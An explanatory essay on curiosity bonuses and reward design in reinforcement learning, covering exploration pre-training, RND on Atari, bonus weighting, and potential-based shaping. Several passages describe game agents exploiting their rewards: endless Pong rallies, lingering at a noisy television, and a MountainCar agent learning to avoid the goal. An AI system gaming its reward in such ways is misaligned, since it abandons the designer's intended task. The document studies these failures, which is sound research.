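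Fine-tuning on the bonus raised the distance on the second level from 32 to 466, while an agent trained from scratch for the same length of time reached 400. On the third level, fine-tuning lowered the distance from 319 to 98. The agent could not get past a certain point and could already predict everything before it, so the bonus, unlike a task reward for distance, fell almost to zero, and the policy got worse as training continued.

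The same researchers also trained an agent on one VizDoom map with the bonus alone, then fine-tuned it on another map with different wall textures, where it earned a task reward for reaching a vest 350 steps away. This agent learned faster and reached a higher reward than one trained from scratch on the bonus and the task reward together. The version that predicts pixels failed on the new map.

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) found existing methods hard to compare, so they turned this procedure into a standard test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*). An agent first explores without a task reward and then adapts to a task with one. The benchmark has twelve control tasks in three simulated domains, and they released code for eight methods. All eight made progress, but none solved the benchmark.

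The original agents were model-free: they learned a policy directly, without a world model. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) combined several of the exploration methods with agents that learn a world model. These agents performed better on the benchmark than the model-free ones when learning from images.

### Training a new policy inside the world model

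Plan2Explore, the agent that Sekar and colleagues built to seek disagreement among its models, first explores and stores what it observes. The researchers then supply a reward function for the task and use it to label every stored step with a reward. A reward predictor learns from these labels, and a new policy trains on imagined sequences using the predicted rewards. If the policy doesn't perform well enough, the agent can collect some episodes of the task and train further.

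One of the test bodies is the Cheetah, a simulated running robot. For running backwards at v metres per second, the reward is

r = max(0, min(v/10, 1))

A stored step at 4 metres per second backwards gets a reward of 0.4, one at 12 gets 1, and any step forwards gets 0. If the task changes to running forwards, the researchers relabel the same steps and train another policy, without having the agent explore again.

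Sekar and colleagues call the result zero-shot when the agent takes no further steps in the environment after exploring. The new policy still depends on a task reward, since it learns from a predictor trained on reward labels. The method also requires a reward function that can be applied to recorded experience. This is easy in a simulator, where the robot's speed is available, but could be harder for a real robot that has recorded only camera images.

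Plan2Explore was tested on 20 control tasks, with images as the only input and three runs per setting. Its zero-shot performance was better overall than that of earlier exploration methods and close to that of Dreamer, a similar agent that received the task reward throughout. It did better than Dreamer on one task, in which a one-legged robot has to hop.

In a second test, the agent explored for 1,000 episodes and then collected 100 to 150 episodes with the task reward. It was then competitive with Dreamer on all the tasks shown, although Dreamer had trained on the task reward in every episode.

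The Cheetah experiment shows why reward-free experience can be more useful than task experience. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to run forwards, then used its experience to train policies for running backwards, flipping forwards and flipping backwards. Dreamer did about as well as an agent that had explored at random, and Plan2Explore beat Dreamer on all three tasks. An agent rewarded for running forwards has little incentive to try running backwards. However, all four tasks use the same body in the same environment, so the result doesn't show that the model would be useful in a different one.

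### Twenty-four bonuses in one agent

Few earlier studies compared many bonuses using the same learning algorithm. Keller and colleagues put 24 bonuses into DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. Nine are curiosity bonuses, such as prediction error, disagreement and RND. Four reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. The other eleven, including DIAYN, reward it for controlling what happens or for developing skills that are easy to tell apart.

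The researchers also varied how the world model learns to represent observations. One version reconstructs each observation, as DreamerV3 normally does. Another predicts a compressed summary of the next observation, and a third matches its internal state to a summary of the current one. The bonuses could affect the world model only through the experience the agent collected, so differences between bonuses with the same kind of world model reflect the value of that experience.

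"Zero-shot" here means that the researchers test the agent's task policy before the agent has collected any experience in pursuit of the task. While the agent explores, it has two policies. The exploration policy learns from the bonus and chooses the agent's actions. The task policy practises in the world model on rewards from a predictor, which learns from the task rewards that the environment gives during exploration. Neither the task policy nor the reward predictor affects the exploration policy or the world model.

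The agents explored for one million steps in each of 25 control tasks, with readings from the robot's own body as input. Many of the bonuses reached 100% of the return of an agent trained on the task reward, the highest useful score on this measure. The overall score is an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so it can reach 100% even if some tasks remain unsolved.

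The other test was Craftax Classic, a faster version of the survival game Crafter, which the agents learned from images. After five million steps of exploration, the best combination of bonus and world model reached 51% of the reference score. Many of the bonuses for rare states and for skills had beaten random exploration in the control tasks but offered no benefit here.

Images alone don't explain the gap, because the simulated walker's zero-shot performance remained strong when it learned from images. Keller and colleagues point to the structure of Craftax, where many achievements depend on earlier ones, so the agent has to plan far ahead and remember what it has done, and the world model has no regular physics to rely on.

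### Transfer to other tasks

The standing, walking and running tasks use the same simulated walker and surroundings and differ only in their reward. Keller and colleagues let agents explore in the standing environment, then trained a separate policy for each task. They compared these policies with ones trained on the experience of an agent rewarded for standing. Curiosity gave the largest gains on walking and running, which agrees with the Cheetah experiment.

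Controlling a robot arm in a simulated kitchen was harder. The agents explored for one million steps, and the researchers tested six tasks, including moving a kettle, flipping a light switch and sliding a cabinet open. With RND, the arm succeeded every time at the microwave task. No bonus led to success with the hinged cabinet. Only one bonus, which rewards rare states, led to any success with the bottom burner, at 20%. A task policy can't easily learn something that never happened during exploration, but the experiment doesn't show whether this caused the failures.

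### Adapting with a little task experience

Keller and colleagues then let the agents practise the task itself, starting with an untrained policy as in their comparison of simple and elaborate bonuses. The new policy first trained for 5,000 updates inside the frozen world model. The agents then collected new experience while pursuing the task, and the task reward could now change the world model too. Because the old policy was discarded, any benefit from earlier training had to come from the world model and the stored experience.

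In Craftax, the best result came from Never Give Up, the bonus that combines RND with novelty within the current episode. After 500,000 steps on the task, the agent pre-trained with this bonus had a return of 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps, roughly six times as many, to reach 15.8.

That comparison doesn't count the five million steps of exploration. For a single task, the pre-trained agent used 5.5 million steps in total to reach the performance that the agent trained from scratch reached in 3.1 million. Pre-training would save steps with two tasks in the same world, if both benefited equally, because exploration and adaptation would take 6 million steps and training twice from scratch would take 6.2 million. Pre-training also makes sense when steps without a task reward are much easier to collect than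 steps with one. Keller and colleagues caution that the two learning curves used slightly different evaluation methods, so the ratio is approximate.

They credit Never Give Up's memory for its success in Craftax. But their agent's exploration policy trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps, and the bonus compares each imagined state only with earlier states in the same sequence. So the advantage can't come from remembering a whole episode, and it may have more to do with how the two kinds of novelty combine.

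Keller and colleagues also varied how long the task policy practised inside the frozen world model before they tried it on the task, giving it 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates. For the walker learning from images, more practice improved performance both before and after adaptation. In Craftax, 50,000 updates improved zero-shot performance but made the later adaptation worse, and 500,000 made adaptation much worse with no further zero-shot gain. The researchers suggest that the model is accurate about familiar situations but poor at predicting the transitions needed for further progress, so a policy that practises in it too long becomes committed to what the model already covers.

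These results help interpret the Crafter experiments in which agents trained only on a bonus earned no more task reward than random play. An exploration policy can score that poorly and still collect experience that helps a later policy learn the task. But the Crafter agents were trained for only one million steps and with a different learning algorithm, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

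### Adding the bonus to the task reward

The most common use of a bonus is to add it to the task reward. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tried this briefly on five Atari games with sparse rewards, giving the bonus a weight of 0.01. After 100 million frames, the average score was higher with the bonus in four of the five games. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it was 2,505 with the bonus and 1,783 without it, but in *Private Eye* the bonus lowered the score from 5,020 to 3,037.

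The average score in *Venture* rose from 0 to 416, with a standard error of 416. Since there were three runs and no negative scores, one run must have scored about 1,250 and the other two nothing. Burda and colleagues saw no large difference overall and had not tuned the weight.

The paper that introduced RND has a stronger test. There, Burda and colleagues added their separate value estimates for the two rewards:

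V = V_E + V_I

where V_E is the expected return from the game's score and V_I the expected return from the bonus. The table compares RND with the same algorithm, PPO, trained on the score alone.

| Game | RND and score | Score alone | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
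| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best agents trained on both the score and the bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Agents trained on the bonus alone found at most 21, so the score added little to the number of rooms found. It had more effect on how reliably the agent played, because the score, unlike the bonus, keeps rewarding the agent for collecting the same key. Burda and colleagues similarly suggest that the score preserves useful behaviour.

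### Evidence against the bonus

The main evidence on the other side is a benchmark by Ali Taïga and colleagues, in which bonuses helped in *Montezuma's Revenge* but not in the other hard games. Every agent used Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several improvements to learning from a game's score, and trained for 200 million frames.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, ε-greedy exploration did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached about 2,500 points. Pseudo-counts with the simple density model from 2016 reached 5,000, so the newer bonuses did not improve on the oldest one. In *Gravitar*, the bonuses did clearly worse than ε-greedy.

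On the Atari benchmark's five tuning games, four of them easy to explore, ICM and RND matched ε-greedy exploration, and pseudo-counts did worse in every game except *Seaquest*. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights and gives no bonus, was the most consistent method across all the games. Ali Taïga and colleagues say this is because an agent with NoisyNets maximises the game's score, while a bonus changes the reward and can draw the agent away from points it could easily collect.

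The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Both find a large benefit in *Montezuma's Revenge* and none in *Solaris*. They differ most over *Venture*, where PPO without a bonus scored zero but Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration did as well as Rainbow with a bonus. An improvement over a weak learner may disappear with a stronger one, and Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that better learning algorithms account for much of the progress on these games. But their RND agents lacked the separate value functions and the non-episodic return, and trained for about a tenth as many frames. Their results show that adding a bonus is not enough, but they don't rule out a benefit for a carefully built RND agent.

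### Playing with deadly objects

The bonus still influences an agent's behavior when the task reward is added. The RND agents that kept "dancing with skulls" and other deadly objects in *Montezuma's Revenge* were also learning from the game's score. Burda and colleagues judged from V_E, the agent's estimate of its future score, that such an agent had already collected the points it could reliably get. They observed something similar in *Pitfall!*.

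This is partly because, once V_E is close to zero, V is almost equal to V_I, and the agent behaves much as if curiosity were its only reward. It expects no points, so it loses none by dying. It also loses little of the bonus, because the bonus's return continues into the next game. The reward therefore gives the agent no strong reason to avoid the skull. The bonus itself may fade slowly because such moments are rare.

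Burda and colleagues report seeing the behaviour while watching the agents, but they did not count how often it happened or test why. It hardly affects the score, so it wouldn't show up in a table of results, though someone who cared whether the character survived would notice it at once.

Designs with two policies avoid the problem by training one on the bonus and the other on the task reward, as in Plan2Explore and the agents of Keller and colleagues. After exploration, the researchers can run the task policy by itself, and it has no incentive to seek out rare dangers.

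### Choosing the weight

An agent with a single policy needs a suitable weight on the bonus. Suppose the exit is 100 steps away and gives a reward of 1, while a spot nearby gives a bonus of 0.01 for every step the agent stays there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, for walking to the exit and 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 for staying. The agent will stay unless the weight on the bonus is below 0.37. But if the weight is zero, an agent that has never reached the exit has no reason to look for it. Ideally the weight stays high until the agent finds the task reward and then falls.

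Researchers have tried several ways to automate this. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 2022 method that reduces the weight when exploration is no longer needed and a 2023 method that switches between bonuses according to how much task reward each seems to bring. Both apply one setting everywhere at any given time. Their own method, ACWI, learns a different weight for each state:

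reward = task reward + α · β(s) · bonus

Here α is a fixed constant, and a small network computes β(s) from the state s. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task reward that follows. For example, it raises the weight in a room where novelty tends to come before success and lowers it in a room where novelty does not.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested ACWI with ICM on five MiniGrid tasks, such as finding a key and unlocking a door, and compared it with ICM at five fixed weights, averaging five runs for each setting. On four of the tasks, ACWI learned faster early on and varied less between runs. The best fixed weight differed from task to task. In two tasks where they tracked ACWI's weights, most had fallen to the lowest permitted value by the end of training. An agent like the one playing with skulls has no such decline.

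The comparison has two weaknesses. ACWI multiplies the bonus by an α of 0.001 and by a β between 0.1 and 2, while the fixed weights ranged from 0.1 to 2. The paper doesn't make clear whether the fixed weights were also multiplied by 0.001. If they weren't, the fixed-weight agents received far larger bonuses, and some of ACWI's advantage may come simply from its smaller bonus. The researchers also rescaled the bonus within every batch, so surprising steps kept receiving about the same bonus however small the prediction errors became. The fixed-weight bonuses therefore never faded, and a method that learns to lower them would have an advantage that it might not have over an ordinary, fading bonus.

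The fifth task was a large empty room with a goal square and no intermediate steps. Nearly every attempt early in training earned no reward, so the network had no correlation to learn from. The weight stayed near its starting value, and ACWI did no better than a fixed weight. ACWI can adjust the bonus only after the agent has begun to find the task reward, so it can't help the agent find that reward for the first time.

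## What the evidence says about judging a reward

A designer who tries several weights on a bonus and keeps the one whose agents score highest is judging the reward by behaviour. To judge it by fidelity, the designer would compare how the reward and the task rank the same games, without training any agents. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same bonus.

### The two standards as formulas

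Let M be the environment and L the learner, meaning the algorithm together with its networks, settings and amount of training. Write L(r, M) for the policy that the learner reaches by training on reward r in M, and D for the designer's score, such as average points per game. Then

behaviour(r) = D(L(r, M))

This version scores the final policy, while the optimal reward problem scores everything the agent does while learning. The two scores can differ for an agent that finds many rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* and later stops collecting points.

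For fidelity, take a set of behaviours, such as recorded games, and let R be the total reward that r gives each one. Then

fidelity(r) = share of pairs of behaviours that R and D put in the same order

A reward equal to the score has a fidelity of 1, and so does a reward equal to three times the score plus five. A reward unrelated to the score would agree with it on about half the pairs.

Only the first formula includes the learner, so researchers can calculate fidelity from recorded play. Matusch and colleagues' correlations between intrinsic measures and game score are a rough measure of fidelity. For a bonus, fidelity also changes during training as the bonus fades.

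Fidelity also requires the designer to have a ranking that a reward can express. Bowling and colleagues (2023) proved that a reward can do this only if the designer's preferences meet five conditions, a theorem discussed in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025). One condition, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same third option not reverse the preference between them.

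Some reasonable goals fail this condition. Suppose a foraging robot should gather as much food as it can while keeping its risk of breaking down to at most 10%. Plan A brings in 8 units of food at a 15% risk, and plan B brings in 3 units at 5%. The designer prefers B, because A breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each day and, on tails, stays at home with no food and no risk. Plan A then averages 4 units at 7.5%, plan B averages 1.5 units at 2.5%, and the designer prefers A. If a robot maximises average reward, this reversal can't happen, because halving both rewards leaves the larger one larger.

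So no single reward matches this goal perfectly. The behaviour standard has the same limit if D is an average of a single quantity, but a designer can measure food and breakdowns separately after training.

### Three players of *Pong*

The difference between the standards is easiest to follow with a small example. The numbers here are invented.

| Player | Result | Score | Hits per point | Total hits |
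|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick winner | 21–0 | +21 | 2 | 42 |
| Rallier | 21–20 | +1 | 50 | 2,050 |
| Random player | 0–21 | −21 | 0 | 0 |

This example gives the agent a bonus of 1 for each hit. A real bonus would fade as rallies became predictable, but a fixed one is a simple way to model the long rallies that Burda and colleagues observed.

The designer ranks the quick winner first, the rallier second and the random player last. The bonus ranks the rallier first, the quick winner far behind and the random player last. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs, so the bonus has a fidelity of two thirds, but they disagree on the quick winner and the rallier, the pair that matters most to someone who wants to win.

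Suppose a learner trains on hits alone and becomes the rallier. It scores +1, which is 22 points above random play, so it would count as a success in a study that compares curious agents with random ones. That is correct by the behaviour standard, but the comparison can't show that the same learner might have scored 20 points more with a different reward.

Adding the score helps only if the bonus has a small enough weight, w. The quick winner then earns 21 + 42w and the rallier 1 + 2,050w, so winning quickly earns more only if w is below 20/2,008, or about 0.01. With rallies of 500 hits, the limit falls to about 0.001. A weight that works for a less skilled learner can therefore fail for one that keeps the ball in play longer.

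### Unfaithful rewards that work better

Agents trained on curiosity alone have passed levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and explored most of the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, although the bonus was not defined in terms of levels or keys. This is strong evidence that a reward can produce competent play without specifying the task.

A defender of fidelity can answer that these games put new things along the path to success, so the bonus happened to rank play much as the score does. Showing that fidelity isn't needed requires cases where a less faithful reward produces better behaviour than a more faithful one.

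Singh and colleagues found such a case in their 2009 paper. Their simulated animal lives in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds no fitness, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, gave each animal a lifetime of 75,000 steps and compared the average fitness.

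The obvious reward, which pays only for not being hungry, did very poorly. The best one also distinguished thirst:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry animal thus loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty of this kind, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. With some rewards, the animal was thirsty far less often and its fitness was lower, because the reward made drinking too attractive. A reward that differs from the designer's goal can therefore help, but how much it differs matters.

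Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an agent's reward should often differ from its designer's. Real agents have limited planning, memory or computation, and a different reward can help make up for those limits.

The test environment has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent, a simulated bird, eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The agent's reward can also include a recency bonus, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.9 for one last taken ten steps ago.

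In one experiment, the bird could not detect the worm until it stood on the same cell, and it could not remember which corridors it had checked. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mix of the two rewards.

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Limited agent, designer's reward only | 0.0000086 |
| Random moves | 0.0060 |
| Limited agent, best mix with recency | 0.0745 |
| Agent that remembers which corridors it has checked | 0.1153 |

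With the designer's own reward, the limited agent ate about one worm in 116,000 steps. The best mix gave the recency bonus a weight of 0.989 and the worm a weight of 0.147. With that mix, the limited agent ate about 65% as many worms as the agent with a proper memory, even though most of the reward came from the recency bonus, which rewarded something the designer didn't care about.

Another experiment in the same corridors let the agent see the worm's position and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The recency bonus helped most at intermediate planning depths. Agents that planned no steps ahead moved at random whatever the reward, and agents that planned eight or more steps ahead already did as well as possible with the designer's reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's.

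If they are right, the two standards differ in practice because learners are limited, and they converge as learners improve. But in both studies the researchers used the designer's score to choose the reward. The results support adding something like curiosity to a goal, or adjusting the goal to suit the learner, but they don't show that an arbitrary bonus will do as well with no task reward.

### One added television

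The strongest evidence for the fidelity standard is how easily good behaviour disappears. In Burda and colleagues' maze, adding a television drastically slowed learning, although the bonus formula, the walls and the goal stayed the same. A good score in the original maze did not indicate that this would happen.

A designer could have predicted the problem on paper by comparing how the reward ranks different behaviours. Repeatedly pressing the remote control produces more prediction error in the long run than walking to the goal, so it earns more reward.

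An agent can also stop behaving well without any change to its environment. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) trained agents on a version of MountainCar in which the car has to reach a flag. The task reward is −1 per step, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. They added a reward for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, which seems sensible because the flag is high up.

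Early in training, the car climbed higher with this reward than without it. Later, the agent learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it ended the episode and stopped the reward for distance. A designer who judged the reward by early behaviour would have approved it, even though it later taught the agent to fail. Lidayan and colleagues warn that more powerful algorithms may get better at finding such behaviour. This complicates the idea that the choice of standard matters less as learners improve, because a better learner can do worse at the task when the reward doesn't match it.

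In the same maze, however, agents trained only on a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere never found the goal, even though that reward was perfectly faithful with or without the television.

### Replies from both sides

A supporter of the behaviour standard can point out that the definition includes the environment and the learner. D(L(r, M)) applies only to the given M, so the television doesn't refute an earlier result from a different environment. Singh and colleagues average over a set of environments, so a designer who expects televisions can include an environment that has one.

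This is logically right, but the designer has to know what to include. Burda and colleagues built the television on purpose, whereas the sticky actions that trapped one of their agents between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* were a standard part of the test. To check for fidelity, the designer also has to think of the remote control before comparing it with anything.

Zheng and colleagues found that rewards learned from many lifetimes of experience still worked for new kinds of learners and when the environment's dynamics changed, while copied policies carried over poorly. They attribute this to rewards containing knowledge of what to do, rather than how to do it as policies do. Their search for these rewards used the task reward, so a hand-written curiosity bonus may not carry over as well.

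The other reply is that nobody meant the bonus to define the goal. Zheng and colleagues describe extrinsic rewards as defining the task and intrinsic rewards as signals that help the agent learn. Burda and colleagues go further and treat the game's score as a proxy for exploration, rather than the bonus as a proxy for the score. By that reasoning, it is unfair to criticise a bonus for ranking an agent that keeps rallying above one that wins quickly.

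The reply works well when the agent also receives a task reward, which states the goal. It is weaker when curiosity is the only reward, because a good enough learner will then do whatever earns the largest bonus. If the researcher wants to use the final policy, the bonus has served as its goal, even if nobody intended that. If the researcher discards the policy and keeps the world model and the stored experience, as Keller and colleagues did, the bonus only has to send the agent to informative places.

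Hamidi and Deacon raise a more basic doubt about whether a ranking exists at all. They describe evolution as partly an open-ended search for novelty, which produces organisms that nobody can place on one scale. For example, there is no fact about whether grass is better than a grasshopper. A designer who wants that kind of variety has no complete ranking for a reward to match. This may be a fair account of evolution, but an agent trained on RND still maximises a single number, which ranks every history it could have. Comparing that ranking with a game's score remains meaningful for anyone who cares about the score.

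### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

Designers worried about unfaithful bonuses can limit themselves to a kind that provably does no harm. The idea comes from reward shaping, which means adding hand-written rewards to guide an agent towards a task.

Careless reward shaping can easily lead an agent away from its task. In the five-cell corridor, suppose a designer adds a reward of 1 for every step to the right, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that walks from the first cell to the exit earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 from the added reward and 0.73 from the task, or about 4.17. An agent that steps right and left forever earns 1 on every second step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so it does better by never reaching the exit.

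Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and give a form that avoids them. The designer assigns a number φ(s), called a potential, to every state. Moving from s to s′ then adds

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose each corridor cell's potential is its number, from 1 to 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. A step from cell 2 to cell 3 adds 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, and the step back adds 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2, so the discounted total for the round trip is 0.7 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.38. Going from cell 2 to cell 1 and back adds −1.1 and then 0.8, which also comes to −0.38, so the agent gains nothing by choosing one round trip over the other.

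The same cancellation works for any path. Over N steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) + … = γᴺφ_N − φ₀

The potentials in between cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᴺφ_N shrinks to zero and only −φ₀ remains. The agent's total return is then the task return minus the potential of the starting state. The return of every policy from that start changes by the same amount, so the best policy for the task is still the best.

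*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of addition to the task reward, apart from rescaling it, may make the best policy worse at the task.

Potential-based rewards still affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for certain common algorithms, an agent makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with the potentials added to its estimates of how valuable its actions are. The potential therefore acts like an initial guess that experience can correct.

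### Potentials based on what the agent knows

Ng and colleagues' potential can't represent novelty because it depends only on the current state, so a cell has the same potential on the first visit and the hundredth. Lidayan and colleagues extend the method by letting the potential depend on the agent's entire history. They describe learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), a decision problem whose state includes everything the agent has experienced so far. The potential could then be, for example, the number of different cells the agent has visited.

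Their first theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. The potentials cancel as before, so a learning algorithm that is best with the added reward is also best without it. They tested this on a system that trains other learners. Each learner had ten pulls to divide between two levers, one that paid out 90% of the time and one that paid out 10%. Rewarding each further pull of the first lever that paid produced learners that kept pulling that lever even when it was the 10% one. When they used the number of these pulls as a potential instead, the system learned faster and still found the best strategy.

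Most researchers train a policy over many episodes. The guarantee for this case also requires that the potential be bounded and never fall during training. Lidayan and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, for any small margin ε, there is a point in training after which the policy with the highest total reward is within ε of the best policy for the task. Within one episode, the cancellation leaves a term that depends on the potential at the end, so a policy can gain by raising this potential. Because the potential is bounded and never falls, its increases eventually become so small that the possible gain stays below ε.

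In MountainCar, the researchers used the greatest distance from the bottom that the car had reached so far, slightly smoothed. Unlike the car's current distance, this number never falls. The agent learned to reach the flag sooner and didn't learn to avoid it. Using the current distance as an ordinary state potential neither helped nor hurt, possibly because the car lost its gains each time it rolled downhill.

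### Rewriting the curiosity bonus

Prediction error doesn't meet these conditions as it stands. Lidayan and colleagues point out that it rises when the agent looks at the television and falls when it looks away, so it doesn't only go up. They replace it with two potentials.

- **Unfamiliar states.** The potential of a state is the error of a fixed model that predicts fixed features of that state, much as in RND. The model may change between episodes but not during one.
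- **New dynamics.** The potential of the agent's history is the best accuracy its forward model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions.

The test environment had eight states in a row, with a task reward only in the last one. In the second and third states, a "watch TV" action moved the agent to one of those two at random. A simple forward model learned all the other transitions after one observation each but mispredicted the result of watching TV half the time. At the strength where the problem began, the ordinary bonus averaged 1 per step of watching. The agent reliably ended up watching TV and earned almost none of the task reward.

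In the rewritten version, the two television states had a potential of 1 and the four furthest states a potential of 3. With a discount factor of 0.95, this part of the bonus is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 for a step at the television and 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85 for moving from the fourth state to the fifth. On average over 20 runs, the agent found the task reward faster than without any bonus and kept collecting it.

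This demonstration uses a tiny problem. The researchers set the familiarity of each state by hand, so the test doesn't show that the method works with learned models and game screens. The agents also received a task reward, which was the point of the test.

### Taking the task reward away

For an agent trained on curiosity alone, the task return is zero whatever the agent does. Apply the same cancellation, and the total return of any policy is

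0 − φ₀ = −φ₀

Every policy from the same start earns exactly the same amount, whether the agent walks to the exit, watches television or does nothing. The reward therefore gives a fully trained agent no reason to choose one policy over another. Because all policies earn the same, the bonus doesn't distort an existing goal, but it can't supply a goal on its own.

A potential equal to the number of cells visited gives an agent no net reason to visit new ones. Suppose the agent has visited 100 cells and γ is 0.99. Each step among familiar cells adds 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 to the reward. Entering a new cell adds 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, which is 0.99 better. But with 101 cells visited, every later step among familiar cells adds −1.01, which is 0.01 worse than before. Discounted over an endless future, those losses total 0.99 and cancel the gain.

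An ordinary novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching a new cell and never takes that reward back, which is why it can drive the agent by itself. For the same reason, it can distort a task. Suppose that, with no task reward, the bonus gives policy A a higher return than policy B. If the designer then adds a task reward that favours B by a smaller amount, A still has the higher total. In the *Pong* example, the rallier earns 2,008 more from hits than the quick winner, and a lead of 20 points can't make up for that unless the weight on hits is tiny.

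### Where the tie breaks down

The tie depends on several conditions, and real training runs often violate them.

**The run must be endless, or the last potential must be zero.** If an episode stops after N steps, the term γᴺφ_N remains in the return, so a policy earns more by ending in a high-potential state. This term is 13% of the final potential when γ is 0.99 and N is 200, and all of it when γ is 1. Lidayan and colleagues remove this effect in MountainCar's state-based shaping by setting the potential to zero at the last step of each episode. Burda and colleagues use a non-episodic return, which comes close to an endless run.

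**Episodes must have the same length.** Suppose the final potential is 10 and γ is 0.99. The discounted potential is 6.05 if the episode ends after 50 steps and 1.34 if it ends after 200, so an agent with a positive potential gains by ending the episode early. The remedy is to add, when the episode ends, all the shaping rewards that the missing steps would have produced.

**The researchers' guarantee for ordinary training applies only after the potential has nearly stopped rising.** A potential based on history, such as the number of cells visited, gives policies different returns within an episode as long as there are new cells to find. A bonus of this kind can therefore push an agent to explore for a while, even with no task reward, and then leave it without a goal. This resembles what happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents trained without the score stopped collecting keys.

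**The learner must look far enough ahead and have finished learning.** For an agent that plans 100 steps ahead with γ at 0.99, a final potential of 10 still counts for 3.7, so the agent will pursue it. At 1,000 steps, it counts for 0.0004. By Wiewiora's result, an agent that starts with high estimates everywhere may try one action after another as each turns out worse than estimated. This exploration is useful but comes from the agent's starting estimates and disappears as they become accurate.

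The argument still holds, with these exceptions. A potential-based bonus can motivate an agent temporarily, which may be enough for a designer who only wants data. But when the conditions hold, the bonus can't keep one policy better than the others at the end of training.

### What a curiosity-only result allows one to infer

Burda and colleagues reported that an agent trained on curiosity alone beat random play in most of the Atari games they tested.

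Under the behaviour standard, the reader may infer that this bonus, with this learner and this amount of training, produced useful behaviour in those games. To judge how useful, the reader needs the score of an agent trained on the task reward for the same time, because the agent that rallies also beats random play. Results with other learners, and in environments with randomness that the agent can trigger, would help show whether to expect the same success elsewhere. A low score doesn't prove the bonus is bad, since the learner may have been too weak to earn it.

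The same result supports much less under the fidelity standard. A trained policy shows roughly which of the behaviours the learner tried earned the most bonus, but not how the bonus would rank a better policy that the learner never tried. To find out, a researcher could record games by both the curious agent and an agent trained on the score, then compare the bonuses for the two sets. The models that compute the bonus would first need to train on both sets. Otherwise the score-trained agent's games might earn a high bonus only because they were unfamiliar.

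A bonus that kept an agent at an activity long after there was anything left to discover, as with long rallies, wasn't acting like a potential that had levelled off. If a task reward is added later, the designer should expect the bonus to compete with it, and should either reduce the bonus's weight or train a separate policy for the task.
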